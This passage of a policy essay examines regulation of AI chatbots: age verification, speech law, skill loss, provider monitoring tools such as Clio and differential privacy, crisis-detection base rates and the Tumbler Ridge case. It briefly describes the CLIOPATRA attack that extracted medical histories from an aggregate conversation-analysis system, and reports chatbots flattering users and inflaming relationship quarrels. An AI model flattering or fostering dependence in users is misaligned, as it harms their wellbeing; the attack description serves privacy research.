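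Age is also a crude guide to who needs protection. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises China's Measures for relying on a single standard to identify vulnerable people, and proposes adding mental condition. This would help a man of 40 with severe depression, who gets no special protection now. But a company would have to collect or infer information about his mental health, which he may not want it to have.

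#### Checking everyone's age

The new American laws that protect only minors also affect adults, because companies have to identify which users are minors. Under SB 1119, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the child's version. If it doesn't know that a user is an adult, it can't change the default settings. A 50-year-old who refuses an age check could therefore be limited to two hours a day with a chatbot, with its memory of her turned off. New York similarly requires companies to treat users as minors until an age check shows otherwise.

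The checks need not be very intrusive. For apps, California relies mainly on the phone's operating system to pass on an age range entered when someone sets up the account. Checking age is harder on websites. Eichen and Leong report that California's proposed standard for them rejects a user's own statement of age but allows facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether the user is a minor. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't depend on a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the information afterwards.

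Ambrose objects to checking everyone's age. He proposes instead that parents switch on a "child flag" when they set up a device, and that apps and websites be required to look for it, so adults would not have to prove anything. But the flag protects only children whose parents set it, and a determined teenager can use somebody else's laptop. It would be a good choice if the main aim were to help attentive parents, but the children most at risk may not have attentive parents.

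#### Speech

Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says S9051B's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. The Florida judge in the *Garcia* case left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. If it is, the objection will affect some duties much more than others.

American courts are usually stricter with laws that restrict speech because of its content than with rules about when or how people may speak. New York's ban on outputs framed as "personal opinions" restricts content, while a daily time limit applies regardless of what the chatbot writes. Courts can strike down content restrictions even when they are meant to protect children, as the Supreme Court did in 2011 with a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The duties on flattery and warmth, which have the best experimental support, are therefore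 among the most exposed to a constitutional challenge. Rules about notifications, payment requests and easy exits should be safer because they mostly concern how the product works.

#### Federal law

Congress could replace all these state laws with a national one, but *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that it has done little so far to regulate AI. In April 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits and turn off notifications and rewards. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. His executive order of December 2025 called for a national law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so companies still have to prepare for the January and July deadlines.

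### Why loss of skill is left out

These laws would do little for the woman who stopped checking her chatbot's answers. She is an adult, she doesn't use a companion app, and she has no crisis to detect. In China, question-answering services are exempt if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction, and so are work assistants and educational tools. California exempts chatbots that employers provide to their staff or that colleges provide only for education. The harms listed in SB 1119 are physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and discrimination, which don't include a student's failure to learn to write an essay.

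This is understandable, partly because legislators were responding to deaths. The California Senate Judiciary Committee justified SB 1119 by citing suicides and the "addictive nature" of chatbots, although the evidence for addiction is weaker than this phrase implies. Protecting children is also popular. The bill passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Few politicians would want to tell adults that a tool they pay for is too helpful. Duan and the other Han Kun lawyers defend China's exemptions, arguing that they focus regulators' attention where emotional manipulation is most likely.

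Yet the evidence doesn't support exempting practical use on the grounds that it is harmless. Zhao and colleagues found that people became less lonely after giving up AI assistants they had used mostly for practical tasks. The trials that found a loss of learning also involved practical work, which these laws mostly don't cover.

None of the existing triggers would work well for loss of skills. Hours of use can't distinguish a student who asks for explanations from one who copies answers, and a questionnaire about emotional dependence would miss both. A design rule is more promising. In the Turkish trial, giving hints instead of answers avoided most of the loss in learning, so a legislature could make hints the default when a known minor asks for help with schoolwork, and let a parent or teacher turn them off.

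Such a rule would interfere little with what students are supposed to be doing, but would be easy to evade. A student who wants the answer can paste the question into another chatbot, or say that it isn't homework. A compulsory version would be hard to justify for adults, because many want the finished code or letter and don't want to learn how to produce it. A company could still offer them a setting that asks for their own attempt first. The woman with the chatbot might have switched it on in January, when she was still checking.

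## What should AI providers have to monitor, and at what cost to privacy?

Before her death, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she had not shared with her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Only she and OpenAI had access to what she had written.

Providers are also best placed to see slower changes. In principle, a provider could compare the January and December messages of the woman who stopped checking her chatbot's answers. But looking for harm may hurt the provider, because evidence of it can drive away customers, attract regulators and help people who sue.

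When ChatGPT users began to lose touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. This may have been an oversight, but the same reporting, reproduced in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes safety researchers who wanted to remind heavy users to take breaks and weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small. The company shelved the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

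### Three levels of monitoring

A provider monitoring obligation could require very different things, and the cost to privacy depends on which.

| Level | What the provider does | What it can find | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Software sorts many conversations and shows staff only totals and summaries | How common a pattern is | Low, if the protections work |
| Research on consenting users | Volunteers answer questions and let researchers use their records | Changes in people's habits and lives | Moderate, and volunteers accept it |
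| Individual detection | Software checks an identified person's conversations, and staff may read the ones it flags | A person who may need help now | High |

Research on volunteers is the best way for a provider to study slow harm, because researchers can ask about life outside the chat. Anthropic tells people who join its interview studies that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use, and may compare their answers across studies to see how their views change. However, people hiding a dependence on a chatbot may be less likely to volunteer.

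### How aggregate analysis works

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, lets staff study millions of conversations without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers.
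3. The system discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes groups that still reveal something private.

If thousands of people ask for help apologising to a partner, an analyst using Clio sees a group with a title like "write apologies to a partner" and its size. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is a weak reason for providers not to do it.

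Clio can't show whether anyone apologised or would once have asked a friend for advice instead. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only conversations, misses rare behaviour and can't prove that a pattern is absent. Sharma and colleagues later used Clio and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations, but they had to assess each conversation separately.

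The results also depend on how analysts word their questions. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use the tool to study how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on a public set of conversations but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

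#### How private the results are

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations, with almost no wrong answers. Anthropic had Imperial College London audit the data from its pilot, and the auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider a determined enough attacker. Their result is evidence of a weakness, not of an actual leak, but it is a good reason not to assume that aggregate data is anonymous.

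*Urania* (2025) describes a system with a mathematical guarantee called *differential privacy*. The system adds random noise so that including or omitting any one conversation changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. In the simplest version, the factor is e^ε, or about 2.7 when ε is 1, and a smaller ε means more privacy. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses the system to study requests to Google's image generator.

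But as *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out, the formal guarantee covers one conversation, not everything a user has written. For someone with ten conversations, the factor in this example could reach e^10, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. Slow harm shows up only across many conversations with the same person, so studying it would require a guarantee that covers all of each user's conversations. That requires adding more noise, which could hide the small groups most at risk.

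### What companies have disclosed

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third, with some people in more than one group.

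OpenAI defined the categories in detailed guides and had outside mental health experts review them. For emotional reliance, its guide distinguishes healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, for example by writing and rating replies. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. OpenAI described no outside check of the prevalence figures and warned that they might change substantially.

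A weekly figure is also of little use for measuring slow harm, because it doesn't show whether the same people are affected each week. The share of users who show heightened attachment over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week. OpenAI could use its own records to distinguish lasting dependence from a bad week, which is a different problem.

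More recent disclosures have been incomplete. OpenAI released its first report on teenage use in autumn 2026. Around the same time, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered failures in the company's warnings to families. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* lists figures that the public still lacked, including how often alerts fail and how long they take to reach parents.

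*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report on a document leaked by an OpenAI employee. According to the document, about 15% of conversations were requests for life advice, and nearly half of those requests were about relationships and other personal problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that the chatbot's relationship advice could inflame emotions. These figures may be more useful than the 2025 estimates to a regulator concerned with diffuse harm, because they cover ordinary use by people who may not be ill.

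### Crisis-detection duties

American states already require AI providers to detect some individual users at risk, but only in crises. All twelve state companion chatbot laws require providers to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to help. Tobey and colleagues note that several laws also cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards others.

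The Colorado, Georgia and Oregon laws also require procedures for escalating cases with repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law, the most specific of the three, requires the provider to offer "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices and expertise if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information.

Suppose a man mentions suicide on Monday, receives a helpline number, and mentions suicide again in a new conversation on Thursday. A provider that checks each conversation separately would treat Thursday's message as the first. It would have to keep a sensitive record about him to recognise the repetition.

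OpenAI already keeps "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In its own tests across several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes.

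Similar notes about reliance could show that the woman with the chatbot had stopped checking its answers. But the provider would have to keep files on the habits of millions of healthy adults to prevent a harm that researchers have barely measured, which is hard to justify unless they ask for it.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose a detector flags 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its *specificity*). At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, a million users include 1,500 people with these signs and 998,500 without. The detector flags 1,350 of the first group and 9,985 of the second, so the share of correct alerts is:

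1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

Although the detector is reasonably good, most of its alerts are wrong because so few users show the signs, a problem OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its estimates. For half the alerts to be right, its specificity would have to be about 99.86%.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on how the provider responds to an alert. There are about 7.4 wrong alerts for every right one, so a response is worthwhile only if it does at least 7.4 times as much good for someone who needs it as harm to someone who doesn't. Showing a helpline number easily passes this test, because it may lead someone in danger to call and takes only a few seconds of a novelist's time if the alert was set off by a scene about suicide.

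Calling the police probably fails that test. Officers would visit seven people who weren't in danger for every one who was, and American police have killed people during such visits. A visit might also hurt the person in crisis, and others might stop confiding in chatbots if they expected the police to come. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI's policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

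Human review helps, but it is slow and expensive. Applied to OpenAI's 800 million weekly users, this detector would produce about 9 million alerts a week. If each alert took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need almost 19,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with its current workload.

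If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about 71% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But the two checks together would miss 19% of the people showing signs of danger. The real result would probably be worse, since reviewers may misjudge the same passages the software does.

Notifying someone the user trusts is a sensible option between referring the user to a helpline and calling the police. ChatGPT lets adults name a trusted contact, whom it may notify if its software and trained reviewers find a serious risk of suicide. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* stresses that this is not an emergency service. A false alarm could still be embarrassing, but the user has chosen who would receive it.

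### When knowledge should create a duty to act

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at her former school, and then killed herself. In June 2025, OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them.

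OpenAI has asked the courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it argues that it does not have the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers suggest that the safeguards often worked and that there was a pattern somebody could have noticed, but they don't show what staff knew at the time.

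The base-rate problem is a weaker excuse here than for an automatic alert because, if the allegation is true, trained people had already read the conversations and thought them dangerous. A duty to warn could reasonably begin when a qualified reviewer finds a credible threat to other people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published after the shooting, says the company notifies the police of imminent and credible risks to others, even if the user has not stated a target, method and time.

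EU law already imposes a similar duty. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that hosts users' content must tell the authorities if it learns of a likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as hosting, and the duty doesn't cover suicide because suicide is not a crime.

Slow harm requires a different duty because there may be nobody to rescue. The provider usually learns something about its product, such as that its relationship advice makes quarrels worse, and can act on this by changing the model, without identifying anyone. A regulator could require the company to respond to such a finding within, say, 90 days, in a signed statement of what it will change or why it will change nothing. Under this rule, OpenAI could still have rejected the break reminders, but someone would have had to sign a statement explaining why.

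### Legal limits on monitoring

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives health data extra protection. A label marking someone as possibly suicidal almost certainly counts as health data, even if software only inferred it, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. To process this data, a company needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person can't consent, and someone typing to a chatbot usually can.

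Aggregate analysis avoids only part of the problem. Truly anonymous totals fall outside the GDPR, but software has to process identifiable conversations to produce them. Legislators could resolve this in the monitoring law, since the GDPR allows EU or national law to authorise the use of health data for a substantial public interest or for statistics, with safeguards.

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids governments from imposing a general duty on intermediaries, such as hosting services and search engines, to monitor the information they transmit or store. Under an earlier version of this rule, the Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that a court could not make a social network filter everything its users posted for copyright violations. The ban does not stop companies from monitoring voluntarily.

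It is unclear whether the ban protects chatbot providers. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine suggests that the ban covers its search function, and a provider could argue that it is also a host because it stores users' messages. But a chatbot writes its own replies instead of passing on someone else's, which weakens the case for protection. A duty to scan every conversation for distress would be the most open to legal challenge. A duty to estimate dependence from a protected sample would be safer, especially since the DSA already requires very large services to assess risks to mental well-being.

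Chatbot conversations are less confidential than many users may expect. American courts protect conversations with a licensed psychotherapist, but that protection does not clearly extend to chatbots. In December 2026 a federal judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The public has a strong interest in that case, but lawyers in an ordinary divorce could also ask for chat logs. A monitoring law should therefore set a short deadline for deleting alerts and notes, and bar companies from using them for advertising.

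### Giving companies a reason to look

The simplest remedy is to make all providers publish the same figures on the same dates, so that no company looks worse merely because it checked. California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires companion chatbot companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. But a low number could mean that few users were in crisis or that the detector missed them. Companies should also have to report missed cases, false alarms and the share of users whose signs of dependence persist for months.

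Figures about rare events need an independent audit because small errors can greatly distort them. The detector in the earlier example would flag 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. The company can correct for this if it knows the detector's error rates. But if it believes the specificity is 98.9% when it is really 99%, its corrected estimate will be 0.04% instead of 0.15%. An auditor could check a sample of conversations by hand, under strict confidentiality, and run test conversations through the detector. The DSA already requires very large services to pay for yearly independent audits, which could include these checks.

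Lawmakers could also protect companies that find problems in good faith. US hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations, and federal law generally keeps those analyses, though not the patients' original records, out of lawsuits. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's study of whether an update made users more dependent. It should not protect chat logs or a decision to ignore a warning about a particular person. The company should also lose the protection if it fails to act on what it finds, because without these limits the rule would mainly help companies hide what they knew.

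Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's handling of these risks came from employees, though whistleblowers are the last resort. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. An engineer who reveals that a lawful design makes people lonelier may have neither protection. If the law required companies to publish figures on dependence, concealing them would be illegal, and whistleblower laws could more easily cover an employee who exposed the concealment.

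Mandatory reporting of figures and mandatory audits should come first, because they don't depend on a company's goodwill or an employee's courage. Legal protection for what companies find is worth adding only once they are required to look for harms.

### Encrypted, local and open-weight use

Some services process conversations so that their own staff can't read them. This rules out human review but not every safeguard. The model still has to process a message to answer it, so it can offer a helpline number without notifying anyone. An app that runs entirely on a phone can do the same. With the user's permission, the app could also send the provider a count of long sessions, with random noise added, but none of the conversations.

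Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove even these safeguards. Monitoring a person who runs one alone at home would require searching private computers, which would be out of proportion to the harms discussed here.

Unmonitored models also limit how intrusive monitoring of the large services can be. If people believe that ChatGPT will report them, those with the most to hide, including some in real danger, may switch to one of these models, which may not offer a helpline number.
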